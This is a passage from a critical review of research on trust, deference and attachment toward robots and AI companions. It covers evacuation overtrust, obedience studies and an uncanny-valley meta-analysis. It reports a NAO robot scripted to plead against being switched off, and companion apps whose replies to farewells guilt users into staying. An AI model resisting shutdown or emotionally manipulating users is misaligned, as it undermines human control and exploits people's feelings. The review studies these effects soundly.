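Their abstract describes the effects of faces and movement as medium to large, but most of these figures are small to medium. The exception, a correlation of 0.69 for faces (equivalent to a d of about 1.9), comes from a single experiment in which Terzioğlu and colleagues gave 24 people a robot arm with or without a simulated gaze. The same project supplied three of the four results on movement and social presence. The fourth came from a larger study than any of those three, with 110 participants and a robot called Alpha that could gesture, and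 its correlation was only 0.03. The averages therefore suggest that a robot arm seems more like company when it moves and looks around, but they provide little evidence about humanoids.

One of the four comparisons behind the weak result for appearance and social presence involved no robot. Lee and Nass compared a stick figure on a web page with plain text, and people felt a stronger sense of company with the text. Leaving that comparison out would raise the average from about 0.07 to around 0.2, which is still small. The average for trust is more reliable because it draws on 13 results from 912 people. The upper end of its confidence interval is about 0.17 (d = 0.35), so looking human may raise trust a little, but a large average effect is unlikely.

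These figures come from what people said about trust. Xu and colleagues excluded five papers that measured trust only through behaviour, so their averages can't show whether a human shape makes people more deferential. In one experiment they cite, Hinds and colleagues found that people felt less responsible for a shared task when their partner was a humanlike robot than when it was a machinelike one. This hints that a human shape might increase deference, since someone who feels less responsible may also check the robot's work less carefully.

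Humanlike features affected trust more in studies with a physically present robot than in studies with a virtual one. The two sets of studies also differed in other ways, but if the pattern is real, making a robot more humanlike will increase trust more than making an avatar more humanlike.

### Gaze and trust in a robot's answers

In *Robot Pressure*, Stanton and Stevens (2014) tested whether a robot's gaze makes people trust its answers. Fifty-nine psychology students, 51 of them women, played a computer version of the shell game beside NAO, a small humanoid robot. An object disappeared under one of three cups, the cups moved around for four seconds, and the student said where the object was. Each student played 48 rounds at four speeds. NAO asked for the answer while looking either at the student or at the screen, in random order.

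In 16 of the rounds, a hidden operator had NAO comment on the student's answer. In eight of these, NAO agreed with correct answers and corrected wrong ones. In the other eight, it said "Are you sure?" and suggested a wrong cup. At least half of its suggestions to change an answer were therefore wrong, and the students got no feedback after each round to show them which.

Students switched to NAO's answer in 16% of disagreements at the slowest speed and 32% at the fastest. The robot's gaze increased switching only at the fastest speed. At the three slower speeds, students were less likely to accept its answer when it looked at them, although Stanton and Stevens had expected gaze to increase switching at every speed. The effect of gaze differed significantly between speeds, but the evidence was not overwhelming (p = 0.039).

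NAO's gaze also affected the answers students gave before hearing any advice. They answered about 0.6 seconds sooner when the robot looked at them, and were more accurate at the second-slowest speed but less accurate at the two fastest. Stanton and Stevens think the gaze put students under pressure, much as a human audience does, which helps people with easy tasks and hinders them with hard ones. At the fastest speed, gaze made students worse at judging for themselves and more willing to accept the robot's judgement. This combination would be worrying in an adviser, but the experiment can't show how much of the greater acceptance was overtrust because the analysis pooled good suggestions with bad ones.

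Even 32% is far below the rates at which Jones and colleagues' participants followed a text chatbot. But the gap doesn't show that people are more sceptical of robots, because NAO offered only one sentence, while the chatbot gave arguments. NAO's other lifelike feature, a slight sway that imitated breathing, didn't affect what students did, though many noticed it.

In a follow-up, *Don't stare at me* (2017), each participant met a NAO that always looked away, stared constantly, or looked at them only when it disagreed. The researchers predicted that looking only when disagreeing would be the most persuasive, but it did no better than looking away. Women were least likely to accept the answers of the robot that stared. According to Western Sydney University's *Women; they just don't trust robots* (2017), they became visibly uncomfortable and kept their own answers, while the staring seemed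 not to affect men. That headline is broader than the finding, which concerned only constant staring. The finding may help explain the first experiment, since nearly all of those students were women.

In other settings a robot's gaze has made people more compliant. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot that looked at people made them feel more moral pressure and encouraged them to donate. People who are being watched may find it harder to refuse a reasonable request, but they may also resent an unreasonable one more. Gaze can also slow people's decisions. In an experiment reported in Robohub's *when humans play in competition with a humanoid robot*, forty people played a game against the humanoid iCub in which two drivers head towards each other and each must decide whether to swerve. They took longer to decide when iCub met their eyes. Gaze may have affected speed differently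 in the shell game because the robot there was a teammate rather than an opponent.

A humanlike body can also convey the wrong message. DeSteno and colleagues (2012) had a robot make gestures that people associate with untrustworthiness, such as crossing the arms and leaning away. The gestures changed how trustworthy the robot seemed and how people treated it in an exchange game. A phone can't make these gestures, so a humanoid's designers have more ways to earn trust or accidentally lose it.

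### The uncanny valley

Lifelike robots also risk falling into the uncanny valley, the drop in liking for figures that look almost human. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed the idea in 1970, based on experience and conjecture rather than data. He expected people to like machines more as they became more humanlike up to that drop, and to like them again only when they were practically indistinguishable from people. He thought movement would deepen the drop.

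Two meta-analyses have since tested the idea, and they seem to disagree. Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*, combined 247 effects from 72 studies and found a large effect (g = 1.01, interval 0.80 to 1.22). With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen reaction to an almost-human figure would be more negative than a randomly chosen reaction to its comparison about 76% of the time. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* combined 131 ratings of real robots by 3,556 people, and its results were inconclusive about whether the valley exists.

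The studies differ mainly in what people looked at. Many of those that Diel and colleagues analysed used images made for research, such as faces that blend a person with a doll. Faces with distorted features gave the largest effect, at 1.46, but this probably exaggerates the problem for real products, because companies wouldn't choose to sell robots with distorted faces. Selections of existing robots, animated characters and people still gave an effect of 1.20, which is harder to dismiss.

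*Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* had the opposite limitation. Its robots were real, but a third of the ratings were of NAO, and few of the others looked very human. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating for human likeness was 2.61 and the highest was 4.14. Within that range, people liked robots more as they became more humanlike. The analysis therefore supports the rising part of Mori's curve but provides almost no evidence about the drop. Movement also made robots seem more human, but not necessarily more likeable.

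Some studies of very lifelike machines found no drop. Diel and colleagues cite work by Bartneck and colleagues in which people reacted no differently to a lifelike humanoid than to a human. But Mathur and Reichling found a valley both in people's ratings of 80 real robot faces and in how much they trusted the robots in an investment game. If that result holds for robots people live with, a slightly wrong face could reduce deference as well as affection.

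Researchers also disagree about why the uncanny valley occurs. One explanation is that features don't match, as when a face has realistic skin but moves stiffly. Xu and colleagues describe a related finding that people told a computer character less about themselves when its face was humanlike and its voice mechanical, or the reverse. If this explanation is right, improving only one part of a robot could make it creepier. Gray and Wegner instead proposed that people find a machine uncanny when it seems to have feelings. They tested the idea partly with a written description of a supercomputer, so a chatbot that claims to feel lonely might cause some of the same unease even without a face.

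### Voice companions and human-looking ones

Merrill, Kim and Collins asked students about human-looking companions. ScienceBlog's *We may not be ready for realistic robot companions* quotes Merrill as saying that people seemed "more comfortable" with companions that had only a voice, and that robots that look almost human may be "a little too creepy". The study's results are weaker than these remarks suggest.

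In the study, 106 students watched edited scenes from the television drama *Black Mirror*. In every version, a lonely woman called Martha first chats by text with an AI companion named Ash. Sixty students then saw her talk to Ash by phone, and 46 saw her with a robot Ash that looked human. All the students rated how useful such a companion would be to lonely people and whether they would recommend it.

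Neither rating differed significantly between the two groups. The version of Ash explained about 0.6% of the variation in each rating, equivalent to a d of about 0.15. Merrill and colleagues did find that, among students who heard only the voice, those who felt a stronger sense of Ash's presence thought more highly of it. They found no such relationship among students who saw the robot. These results are correlations within each group, so they don't show that students preferred the voice.

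The uncanny valley explanation is also a guess, because the researchers didn't ask students why they answered as they did. A human actor played the robot, and the researchers excluded 11 students who saw that version because they failed to identify which kind of AI they had watched. The two versions also told different parts of the story. Students were judging a fictional product for somebody else, and their answers may have little to do with how they would feel about a robot of their own.

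*Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* compared a voice alone with a voice and a virtual human. Participants talked to the agent in both forms and trusted the voice alone slightly more, by 0.45 points out of 10. Only ten people took part, all with a background in psychology, and they were pretending to be stressed first-year students. In a group that small, one person who trusted the virtual human 4.5 points less than the voice alone could have produced the whole difference. The two versions also used different companies' products, so the virtual human may have sounded worse.

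The interviews are more informative than the averages. Younger participants tended to say the figure's expressions helped them trust it, while older ones felt pressure or stigma. One participant liked the voice alone because it left room to "imagine someone they trusted". Merrill and colleagues similarly suggest of their own results that people who only hear a companion may imagine the rest favourably. When a companion has a face, the designer has chosen details that listeners could otherwise imagine for themselves, and some people will dislike those choices.

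### Attachment without a human shape

One claim about companion robots is that looking human deepens people's attachment to them. An opposing claim is that it repels people or exposes the machine's shortcomings.

For the first claim, the closest evidence on dependence is *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (Liu, Shih and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 666 people in China who used AI companions. Those who found the AI one standard deviation more humanlike scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on problematic emotional dependence, after accounting for how far the AI met their psychological needs. However, people were surveyed only once, so the link could also arise because people who depend on an AI come to see it as more human. The questionnaires on humanlikeness and dependence also both touched on whether the AI seemed to understand the user, which would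 raise the correlation regardless of the cause.

These companions were apps, and their users saw humanity in the conversation without any body to look at. A lifelike face can make an AI seem human, but the survey suggests that much of that impression may already come from words.

Appearance seems to matter even less to how much people say they like a robot. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* found that the model of robot explained about 20% of the variation in how human it seemed but only 4% of the variation in how likeable it was. If a robot had to look human to win people's affection, the second figure should be larger, though liking a robot is not the same as being attached to it.

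People can also grow attached to machines that don't look human. They name their robotic vacuum cleaners, decorate them and sometimes mourn them when they break, as Banino (2026) notes in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot say it's not a pet*. Owners of LOVOT and adults who lived with BlockBot, a cube with a smiley face, also grew fond of their robots. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* reports that some older people called Hyodol, a doll-shaped robot, their "grandchild". A doll has a human shape but isn't meant to pass for human, so it may have some of the appeal of looking human without causing unease.

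Xu and colleagues' data contain a comparable result for social presence. In addition to the features in the table, they averaged four small experiments on touch, warmth and having a physical body, and found an r of 0.45. Three of the four used animal-shaped robots. The robot Pleo felt more like company when it had warm skin, and so did the robot dog Aibo when it had a real body. Both effects were larger than the average effect of looking human. The comparison is rough because the experiments included only 163 people in all.

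People may like a recognisably mechanical robot more when it has some human features, but recoil from one that looks almost human. Neither reaction determines whether they will become attached, because people form bonds with machines at every level of human likeness.

A human shape could still increase some risks. Schmidmaier and Mayer (2026), in *Embodiment as Sociomaterial Factor in Empathic Agents*, argue that people may credit a humanoid with emotional skills that its makers never gave it. Someone might confide suicidal thoughts to a robot built to fold laundry, which has no procedure for a crisis. Schmidmaier and Mayer also worry that a robot resembling a therapist or teacher would seem to have more authority than it does. These are arguments rather than findings, but they are a reason for caution even if a human face adds little to affection. Their argument about emotional dependence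 also applies to robots that don't look human, such as a robot dog, because it relies on the robot always being in the home.

Some companies have concluded that their robots don't need a human shape. The Familiar is a furry robot animal built by former employees of Disney, Boston Dynamics and Roomba maker iRobot. Colin Angle, iRobot's former chief executive, unveiled the prototype in May 2026, and Banino reports that the company expects to start selling it in 2027. Angle said the next era of robotics would not be "just about dexterity or humanoid form" but about machines that can sustain a connection with people.

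The Familiar is meant to learn its owners' routines and moods. It might nuzzle someone who seems stressed, or invite someone to get up after too long on the sofa. Co-founder Ira Renfrew says it has no screen, no notifications and no business model that profits from the time people spend with it. Renfrew describes success for an owner as being "more connected to your life, not more attached to the machine".

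An animal shape avoids the problem of an almost-human face and may keep expectations modest. Stanton and Stevens mention an experiment in which a realistic avatar spoiled a conversation because people expected more of it than it could do. But the shape alone won't prevent attachment, and a robot seems likely to encourage attachment if it learns its owner's moods and comes over to offer comfort. Banino reports that the robot should cost about as much as owning a pet. If that means a regular fee, the company would profit from owners who can't bear to give the robot up, even if they spend little time with it. The product isn't on sale yet, so nobody outside the company can check whether owners end up more connected to their lives.

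### Whether unease fades

Whether a lifelike robot stays eerie over months of use depends on which explanation of the uncanny valley is right. If the robot is eerie because it violates expectations, the feeling should fade as its owner learns what to expect. If the cause is a mismatch that people perceive automatically, such as a smile that doesn't reach the eyes, the owner may keep noticing the mismatch.

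There is little long-term evidence to decide between them. The longer studies described so far, such as the six weeks with BlockBot and the ten-week PARO trial, used robots that look nothing like a person. Xu and colleagues speculate that humanlike appearances may have lost some of their power as people grew used to them, which would weaken both the attraction and the unease. In the month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots, people's enjoyment faded while their distress at separation grew, which suggests that researchers should measure liking and attachment separately over time. An owner could likewise stop finding a robot eerie without becoming attached to it, or become attached while still disliking its face.

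Households that buy lifelike humanoids such as the UBTech U1 could eventually provide better evidence, but surveying only long-term owners would be misleading. Suppose 100 people buy one, and 70 rate its eeriness at 2 out of 7 while 30 rate it at 6. The average is 3.2. If the 30 return it, the average among the remaining owners falls to 2, even if nobody's rating has changed. Researchers would need to survey the same buyers from the first day onward, including those who return the robot.

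## Robots that people followed into error: evacuation, obedience and conformity

People may do what a robot says even if its face makes them uneasy. The robot in the best-known experiment on overtrust had no face.

### A guide robot in a smoke-filled corridor

For *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire at Georgia Tech with people who had just met a guide robot. The robot had wheels, pointing arms and a sign that read "Emergency Guide Robot", and a hidden researcher controlled it. The 42 participants, mostly student-aged, received $10 each. The researchers told them they would follow the robot to a meeting room and take a reading test, but did not mention an emergency.

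The main experiment involved 26 people. The robot led 13 of them straight to the room and wandered with the other 13. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* describes it leading people in circles or into the wrong room. Each participant then closed the door and started reading, while the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which now had its sign lit and was pointing to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in by was close and had an exit sign.

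All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it lose its way a few minutes earlier. With a group of 13, a perfect score is less certain than it sounds. If the true share of people who would follow such a robot is p, the chance that all 13 do so is p¹³, which falls below 2.5% only when p is less than

0.025^(1/13) ≈ 0.75

The result is therefore consistent with a true share of anywhere from about three quarters to all people who would follow the robot. Even three quarters would be high, given that the robot had just got lost while guiding them.

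Robinette and colleagues then tried to put people off with 16 more participants and three variants.

| Variant | People | On the way to the room | During the fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | 5 | Robot failed, and a researcher said it was broken | Pointed to the back exit |
| Immobilised | 5 | The same | Pointed to the back exit from the spot where it had broken down |
| Incorrect guidance | 6 | The same | Pointed into a dark room blocked by furniture |

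Most people in the first two variants still followed the robot. In the third, two headed for the dark room, two stood beside the robot and waited, and two left the way they had come in. Across the experiment, 95% of participants either followed the robot or stayed with it. Only having the robot make a mistake during the emergency itself dissuaded any participants, and some still followed it or stayed with it.

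Only the dark room is a clear case of overtrust, and that result comes from six people. In every other condition the robot pointed to a real exit, and someone might reasonably suppose that an emergency robot has information that the front door is blocked. Getting lost on the way to a meeting room is also weak evidence about whether a robot can locate the fire exits.

### Why they followed it

Most participants said afterwards that the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody would or could program it to mislead people. People often invent sensible reasons for what they have just done, so other explanations are worth considering too.

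The researchers suspected that people under time pressure were inclined to obey the robot because they saw it as an authority figure. In *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016), the security writer Bruce Schneier wondered how much authority it had, and whether people would trust it more or less than a man in a hazmat suit or an obviously panicky student. The experiment didn't compare the robot with a human guide, so it also doesn't support the Monitor's headline that people trust robot rescuers more than humans.

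Another possibility is that participants trusted the researchers. One of Schneier's readers suggested that the robot stood in for the person who had told people to follow it. According to The Christian Science Monitor, Robinette and colleagues raised similar doubts, saying that participants may have guessed they were in no danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the study. Participants did rate the emergency as unrealistic, though they also reported more confusion, according to the slides in Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*. Someone who thinks a fire is fake loses nothing by following the robot. But in the variants, a researcher had told people outright that the robot was broken, which should have made them less likely to follow the robot if they were simply deferring to the researchers.

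Participants may also have failed to see another option. Wagner notes that they concentrated on the robot and that few noticed the exit sign. But they knew the door they had come in through, and people escaping a building usually leave that way, so the robot overcame a strong habit. The experiment had no comparison group that met a lit arrow on a stand instead of a robot, and people in a smoky corridor might follow whatever is brightest.

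In an experiment by Booth and colleagues (2017) at a university dormitory, the students didn't know they were in a study, so they weren't just playing along. A robot waited at the locked entrance and asked passers-by to let it in. When it carried food, as if making a delivery, individuals let it in about 80% of the time. Fifteen people considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them opened the door anyway, although the university had recently warned students about security. This shows that people will take a risk for a robot outside a laboratory, but nobody tested the obvious comparison, a voice on the intercom claiming to have a delivery.

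### Other evacuation experiments

The Georgia Tech result surprised the researchers because in their earlier simulated office evacuations, people who had seen a virtual robot make a mistake were much less willing to follow it. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) tested ways of restoring trust with 319 participants. An apology or a promise to do better had no effect right after the mistake, but worked when the robot offered it while asking people to trust it again. Giving people a reason to follow, such as a claim that the robot's exit was closer, also worked. A machine that talks fluently could say such things whenever they would help, and so could a phone app.

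People may have followed the robot more in the real corridor than in the simulations because it was physically present. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, propose danger as the cause instead. Someone who feels threatened may be glad to hand over responsibility to a machine, while a player in a simulation has nothing to fear. This is hard to reconcile with the low realism ratings, although even a half-believed fire is more frightening than a picture of one. Unlike the online volunteers, the people in the corridor also had smoke around them, a researcher nearby and an unfamiliar building to get out of. Any of these could have kept them following a robot that they would have abandoned on a screen.

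Results from other trials with physical robots vary widely. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off a smoke alarm on 112 unsuspecting people, alone or in groups, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% followed. This supports the finding that people follow guide robots in an alarm, but the study compared evacuation robot designs and didn't test whether people forgive a robot that has failed. It also isn't independent evidence, because Alan Wagner helped run both experiments.

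In a trial by Boukas and colleagues (2015), published before the Georgia Tech experiment, only about 12% of evacuees followed a physical robot's guidance. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, knew of no other test of a physical evacuation robot with human subjects outside his own group's research. The gap between 12% and 95% is so large that details of the set-up must matter a lot, and "people follow robots in emergencies" is too broad a summary. Progress has been slow partly because a convincing fake fire is difficult to stage. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) says that earlier work left many factors unexplored and proposes virtual reality as a substitute. The first simulations predicted behaviour in the corridor badly, so results from virtual reality would need checking against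 a real robot.

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem, Lakatos and colleagues had participants visit a home companion robot that either worked properly or made obvious mistakes. The robot then made odd requests of them. The mistakes lowered people's opinion of its reliability but didn't substantially change whether they did what it asked. Their compliance did depend on the request itself, including whether its effects could be undone. Jones and colleagues also found that people kept following a text chatbot after noticing its errors.

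### Obedience to a robot in charge

Making people continue a task they want to stop is harder than guiding evacuees, who want to get out and may believe that the robot can help. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) had 27 people rename computer files by hand, in batches that kept getting bigger. Participants knew they were free to leave. The experimenter was a human for some participants and the small humanoid NAO for others, with a hidden operator choosing the robot's lines. When participants tried to leave, the experimenter urged them to continue with a fixed series of increasingly firm prompts.

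After 80 minutes, six of the 13 people supervised by the robot were still renaming files, compared with 12 of the 14 supervised by a person. Some argued with the robot or tried to avoid the work, then reluctantly obeyed. Geiskkovitch, Cormier and colleagues continued the research in *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (2016).

*Obedience to robot* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) tested whether people would obey orders to hurt someone. It used a short version of Stanley Milgram's procedure, in which an experimenter tells the participant to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks are fake, and the other person is part of the research team. This version had ten buttons, and a humanoid robot gave the orders to one group while a human gave them to the other.

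| Task | Who gave the orders | Obeyed to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming files for 80 minutes | NAO | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| | Human experimenter | 12 of 14 (86%) |
| Pressing ten shock buttons | Humanoid robot | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| | Human experimenter | 18 of 20 (90%) |

The robot had less authority than a person in the first experiment and about as much in the second. Neither comparison is precise. Fisher's exact test for the file-renaming figures gives a p of about 0.05, so the advantage of the human could be a fluke. In the shock experiment, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

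√(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 20) ≈ 0.095

which means that true obedience to the robot could be nearly 20 percentage points higher or lower than obedience to the human. The 90% figures also leave little room for one authority to outdo the other. The experiment would have been more informative if the orders had been easier to refuse.

Both robots gained authority from their connection to a university, because the participants had agreed to take part in research and the researchers had put the robot in charge. A companion robot at home lacks that connection, although one that reminds its owner to take pills may gain some authority from the doctor who prescribed them.

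Neither experiment compared the robot with a voice from a loudspeaker. Milgram made a similar comparison with a human experimenter. When the experimenter left the room and gave the orders by telephone, the share of people who continued to the highest shock fell from about 65% to about a fifth. Much of a human authority's power therefore depends on being in the room. If the same is true of robots, a robot supervisor should get more obedience than an app that displays the same orders. But it may not be, because people may feel much less awkward defying a machine face to face than defying a person. This could explain why more than half of the file renamers eventually refused NAO.

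### Agreeing with a group of robots

Robots can also pressure people by outnumbering them. Psychologists study conformity, the tendency to change one's answer to match a group's, with a method that Solomon Asch devised in the 1950s. A participant judges which of several lines matches another in length, after everyone else in the group has given the same wrong answer. The right answer is obvious, but Asch's participants went along with the group about a third of the time.

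In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) replaced the human group with three NAO robots. Children aged seven to nine got 87% of the answers right when alone and 75% when the robots answered first. About three quarters of the wrong answers they gave with the robots present matched the robots' answers. Adults conformed to a group of people but not to the robots.

The children's result matters for any robot in a family home, though it doesn't show that the robots' bodies caused it. Three voices from a speaker might have had the same effect. Whether adults conform to robots depends on the task. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025) lists two earlier experiments in which people did not conform to robots and two in which they did. One of the two that found conformity is by Qin, Chen and colleagues (2022), who chose the title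 *Adults still can't resist* in reply to Vollmer's.

*Humans Conform to Robots*, by Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018), reports an experiment in which 30 adults played a game with three robots. The game relied on judgement, so the right answer was not obvious. People who learned what the robots had chosen switched to the robots' answer 29% of the time, compared with 6% for those who did not know. At first, participants who knew the robots' choices conformed about as often as Asch's participants, but many stopped after the robots got an answer wrong.

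The players responded in a healthier way than the people in the corridor. One difference is that the players could see that the robots were wrong about what they were advising on. People who received feedback on a text adviser's answers similarly learned to discount its advice.

Pusceddu and colleagues ran the most recent of these experiments with two Furhats, which are moving robot heads with projected faces. Seventeen students and researchers chose which of two keywords better fitted each set of images. The researchers had picked images for which an earlier group found both keywords about equally good. After each choice, the robots announced their own choices, and the participant could switch.

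| Who disagreed with the participant | Share of answers changed |
|---|---|
| Neither robot | 0% |
| One robot | 1% to 3% |
| Both robots | 23% |

One robot alone had almost no influence, but when two robots agreed, participants changed 15 of 66 answers (23%). Participants took about 1.4 seconds longer to decide when both robots disagreed with them than when only one did. The answers came from 17 people who worked or studied in the building, but the statistical test treated each answer as if it came from a different person, so it overstates the certainty of the result. Both keywords were reasonable, so switching was not a mistake, and the experiment therefore measures deference but can't detect overtrust.

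The study provides evidence on whether people defer more to a robot they prefer. One of the Furhats described pictures by relating them to human experience ("I believe it is wonderful to have someone taking care of you"), while the other commented on things like the colours. People looked more at the first robot while it was describing a picture and rated it as more loyal, but they were no more likely to change their answers for it. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest difference, but the result fits the other evidence that people can feel warmer towards a machine without deferring to it more.

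Other research that Pusceddu and colleagues review suggests limits to robots' influence. People trust artificial agents more with analytical problems than with social ones, don't always accept a robot introduced as a leader, and follow robots' advice mainly when they think little depends on it. If this last finding holds generally, laboratory games may exaggerate how readily people would follow a robot on something important. The evacuation experiments are an exception, unless the participants knew that the fire was fake.

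### When a robot contradicts someone's memory

A home robot is more likely to give bad advice about medication than about evacuating a building. Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, showed 176 people a video, filmed from the user's point of view, of a Furhat robot acting as a family's healthcare assistant. The robot says it is 4 p.m. and time for the user's medication, but the user remembers that it is due at 5 p.m. Participants then said what they would do in the user's place.

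Of the 176 people, 113 chose the robot's time and 53 the user's. The other ten gave another answer or said they would not take the medication. The paper's figure of 68% following the robot excludes these ten. Including them, it is 64%. People's choices depended heavily on why they thought the robot and the user disagreed.

| Most likely reason for the disagreement | People | Took the medication at the robot's time |
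|---|---|---|
| The user made a mistake | 63 | 87% |
| The clocks had changed | 16 | 63% |
| A fault or wrong setting in the robot | 35 | 46% |
| Somebody else had changed the robot's information | 35 | 34% |

The bottom two rows are worrying because 28 of the 70 people who suspected that the robot's information was faulty or that someone had altered it would still have taken the medicine when it told them to. Wang and colleagues point out that a relative could change a shared robot's settings by accident, or an abuser could do it on purpose.

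The researchers also tested a more transparent version of the robot, which explained where its information came from and showed its records. This changed whom people blamed. With the less transparent robot, 50% blamed the user and 5% thought somebody else had altered the information. With the transparent one, 22% blamed the user and 35% thought somebody else had altered it. The explanation helped people imagine what might have gone wrong, but the rates at which they followed the two versions did not differ significantly.

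A more sociable version greeted the user, recalled earlier conversations, expressed empathy and gestured. Among people who picked one of the two times, 74% followed the sociable robot and 62% followed the plain one. The 95% confidence interval for this 12-point difference runs from about −2 to 26 points, so sociability may have made people noticeably more deferential or had no effect. Trust ratings hardly differed between the two versions.

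Wang and colleagues call the overall result overtrust, but the scenario doesn't justify that term, because nobody in the story knows which time is correct and a written schedule is often more reliable than memory. The memory also belonged to a fictional user, so participants had no memory of their own to defend. Someone who has taken a pill at five every day for a year might be much harder to persuade, or easier if they already worry about forgetting things, as many of the older people who might buy such a robot do.

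### No arm with the same words in text

Most of these experiments used physical robots. The medication study used a video, so it shows only what people say they would do in response to a robot they have never encountered in person. None of the main experiments compared a robot with a text chatbot.

| Experiment | Robot | How people met it | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuation, 2016 | Wheeled guide | In person | The same robot working properly |
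| Renaming files, 2013 | NAO | In person | A human experimenter |
| Shock buttons, 2023 | Humanoid | In person | A human experimenter |
| Judging lines, 2018 | Three NAOs | In person | Answering alone and, for adults, a human group |
| Judgement game, 2018 | Three robots | In person | Not knowing the robots' choice |
| Choosing keywords, 2025 | Two Furhats | In person | One robot or neither disagreeing |
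| Medication time, 2025 | Furhat | On video | Less sociable or less transparent versions |

None of these experiments compared a robot with a text or voice assistant giving the same instruction. Even the one in which a robot asked people to throw books into a bin, either in the room or on a screen, had no text version. The experiments show that people defer to robots, sometimes to a startling degree, but not that they defer more because the robot has a body. Jones and colleagues found that text can lead people into error too, but their figures can't be compared directly with these because answering quiz questions is a different task from renaming files.

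Newer research has not yet filled the gap. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 86 studies of robots that use language models and describe the field as largely exploratory. They excluded chatbots without a body to concentrate on what embodiment involves. That scope is reasonable for a review, but finding out what embodiment adds requires studies that include both robots and chatbots.

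Such a study could use the medication scenario instead of smoke, with the same reminder coming from a phone, a speaker or a robot on the kitchen table. The difficulty is recruiting enough people. If 68% followed the phone and 78% followed the robot, an experiment would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The largest group to meet a robot in the obedience experiments had 20. It is easy to recruit 300 people to watch a video, but part of what the study has to test is the effect of having the robot in the room.

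## When a companion robot is switched off or discontinued

A robot can also ask for something on its own behalf, such as not to be switched off. How people react to losing a companion is a useful test of attachment, because someone only mildly fond of a machine should get over the loss quickly. Distress alone would not meet Khan and Blagrove's stricter definition of attachment. Still, companies have now discontinued or altered enough companions, with and without bodies, to allow a rough comparison.

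### A robot that asked to stay on

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants…* (2018), Horstmann, Bock and colleagues had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with the small humanoid NAO. Each participant planned a week of activities with NAO and played a game in which it asked questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. NAO joked and talked about its birthday with some participants but kept strictly to the task with others. A hidden operator chose its scripted lines.

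The experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker that participants could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, NAO responded with "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not get light again.

| | NAO pleaded | NAO stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Left it on | 13 of 43 (30%) | 1 of 42 (2%) |
| Average hesitation after a friendly conversation | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
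| Average hesitation after a businesslike conversation | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

The plea raised the share of people who left NAO on by 28 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 13 to 42). Most people who heard the plea still switched it off. The hesitation times cover only those who tried to switch it off, so they exclude the people the plea affected most.

Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will. Other reasons included curiosity about what it would do next and fear of pressing the wrong thing.

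People hesitated longest after the businesslike conversation, the opposite of what we would expect if attachment caused the hesitation. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the robot's sudden emotional outburst confused people after such a dry exchange. The standard deviation in that group was 15.4 seconds, larger than the average, so a few people who waited a very long time probably account for much of the difference.

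The friendly conversation made people like NAO more, and those who liked it more felt slightly more stressed afterwards. But the conversation did not significantly affect whether they switched the robot off. The experiment therefore shows compliance with an emotional request more clearly than attachment, which ten minutes is too short to establish. Participants also disagreed about whether the announcement was a request to switch NAO off or a free choice. Some may have switched it off to please the experimenter, and more people might leave it on at home.

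The study did not include a chatbot making the same plea or a robot with a less human shape. A human shape may not be essential, since *It was Tragic* (2025) reports that people gave social meaning to the way an industrial robot moved as it was turned off. Instructions from a researcher can overcome people's reluctance. In one experiment that Horstmann and colleagues review, every participant obeyed an order to destroy a small robot with a hammer, though many giggled as they did so.

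### Apps that object to goodbyes

Some text companions also plead when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of conversations, between 11.5% and 23% included a farewell. Longer conversations were more likely to include one, and the share passed half among some of the longest.

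They then collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six companion apps. In five of them, an average of 37.4% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. Replika's figure was 31% and Character.AI's was 26.5%. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon or implied that the companion would suffer, while others ignored the goodbye. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

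The paper's abstract describes these as "1,200 real farewells", but only the apps' replies were real, because GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user. Each conversation started afresh and lasted just four exchanges before the goodbye, so the audit shows how the apps treat a new user rather than someone who has talked to the same companion for a year.

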